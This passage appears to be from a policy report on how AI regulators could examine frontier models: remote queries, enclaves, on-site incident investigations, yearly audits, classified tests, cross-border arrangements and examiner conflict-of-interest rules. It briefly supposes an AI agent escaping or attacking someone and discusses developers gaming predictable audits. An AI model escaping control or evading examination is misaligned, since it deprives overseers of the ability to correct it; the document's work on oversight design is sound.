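The best tools in AuditBench were black-box, so a developer has good grounds to object to a visit, and the regulator should start with queries. The main reason to visit is to fine-tune the model and examine its training data, which in other experiments uncovered things that prompting had missed. If the developer will allow both in a controlled remote workspace, the regulator can work from its own office and save the travel costs.

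### An incident investigation

After an AI agent has escaped or attacked someone, investigators need logs, transcripts and interviews as much as they need the model. The regulator's staff should therefore go to the developer's premises, with outside specialists from a standing list. The staff can use the regulator's legal powers if the company refuses to hand something over. An enclave would be of little use, because investigators mainly need to learn what happened before anyone set it up.

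As the OpenAI investigation showed, being in the building does not give investigators complete records. Evidence can also disappear before anyone arrives. The regulator should order the developer to preserve its logs and a sealed copy of the model on the first day, and then sample the records for gaps. If it finds any, it should be able to extend the visit.

### A yearly compliance check

An accredited third party can do most of this work remotely. It can read the developer's documents, repeat standard tests through an API and check whether the developer follows its own safety procedures. Stein and colleagues would leave this kind of work to private auditors. Two outside examiners working for ten days would cost about $33,000 at the rates above.

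Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise". A developer that knows what the auditor will ask each year can prepare for it without becoming any safer. The regulator should assign and pay the auditor itself, as the Gujarat experiment suggests. The regulator's own staff should also examine one randomly chosen developer in depth each year, which would give the others a reason to take the ordinary check seriously.

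### A classified national-security test

Some tests contain state secrets, such as nuclear weapon designs. Examiners may process this material only on machines the government has approved for it, which rules out a developer's ordinary servers. Officials with security clearance should run these tests on an approved government cloud, with an enclave protecting the weights. The US National Nuclear Security Administration set a partial precedent in 2024, when it tested Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret environment.

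The chips need not be a major expense. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists a B200 chip at $12.87 an hour in Amazon's American government cloud and about $12.36 in its ordinary US regions. Renting eight for a week would cost about $17,300 in the government cloud, about $700 more than in the ordinary regions. The government cloud is for sensitive but unclassified work, so a classified facility would probably cost more.

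The developer has a strong reason to refuse to put its weights on a machine that a government controls, because an intelligence agency is better equipped than almost anyone to break into an enclave by physical means. If the developer already has an approved secure room, the officials should take the questions there instead. Building and approving a new room could take too long for a model that is about to launch.

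### A regulator without jurisdiction over the site

A regulator has no power to enter a foreign data centre, so it has to rely on the developer's consent or on its own control over market access. Tlaie and Farrell describe remote evaluation as a scalable alternative to on-site inspection until governments agree on rules for visits. An enclave in the developer's country suits this case best, because the weights do not cross a border and the host cannot easily read the foreign regulator's questions.

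This arrangement gives the regulator little control. The regulator cannot itself seal the server, and the developer or its government can stop the examination at any time. A joint examination with a public body in the developer's country, like the UK and US institutes' test of o1, would help, because local officials could inspect the server and check the records while the foreign regulator runs its own tests.

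A small country may have no partner and no market large enough for the developer to mind losing. It can still test the publicly available service through ordinary accounts and read other governments' findings, but it will learn little about the model's internals.

### Combining arrangements

The most useful combination for a regulator with few specialists is third-party staff working on site. The regulator appoints and pays the staff, who report to it, and the developer gives them equipment and access close to an employee's. They would have much the same access as METR has at Anthropic, but the developer would not set the terms.

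Some of the team can work remotely. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information to only some of the auditors, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. If two of the four examiners in the example visited for five days and the team did everything else remotely, travel would cost $3,000 instead of $24,000. An AI model could summarize information that even those two may not see, although someone would have to check that the summary was accurate.

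If no single organisation has all the necessary skills, several can bid together, as FAR.AI's consortium did. Each extra member needs vetting and adds people who could leak something, so the regulator should give each member only the access it needs for its part of the work.

A regulator can also use different arrangements for different parts of the same examination. It could run its secret questions in an enclave, train probes in a workspace and visit the site to inspect training data. The developer should count the exports from all three against a single limit.

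### Where published recommendations disagree

Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site work, but RAND advises keeping third parties away from the weights at highly protected sites, and Trask and colleagues want to let outsiders test a model without entering the building. They disagree partly about what needs protecting, since a supervised visit mainly protects the weights and an enclave also protects the tests.

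The disagreement over whether enclaves can handle models with billions of parameters is largely resolved. In 2025 Tlaie and Farrell wrote that nobody knew, but Tlaie's later test with Pour Demain showed that they can, and McCann-Sayles and Verma judged the speed good enough.

Recommendations on record-keeping conflict more directly. Tlaie and Farrell want a permanent log of who accessed the model and which computations they ran, so that investigators can check it months or years later. Uuk wants developers to switch off such logs when the Commission asks. A regulator could satisfy both recommendations by keeping the detailed log instead of the developer.

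Proposals also differ on how soon someone who has worked for a developer may examine models. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period. Uuk would allow people to come straight from a developer until 2 August 2028, because there are so few qualified candidates. After that date, Uuk would exclude anyone who had a conflict of interest with any developer in the previous 12 months. Both before and after that date, Uuk would bar examiners from joining a developer for 12 months after their appointment.

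Other EU agencies are stricter. According to Uuk, the European Medicines Agency excludes experts who were employed by the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years, and the European Food Safety Authority requires experts to declare their interests from the past five years. Applying the medicines agency's rule to AI now would exclude many of the people who know how these models work. Uuk's transition period is more practical, but it would let someone examine the company they left a month earlier. The Commission could keep most of the transition period's benefit by admitting recent employees and barring them only from examining their former employer.
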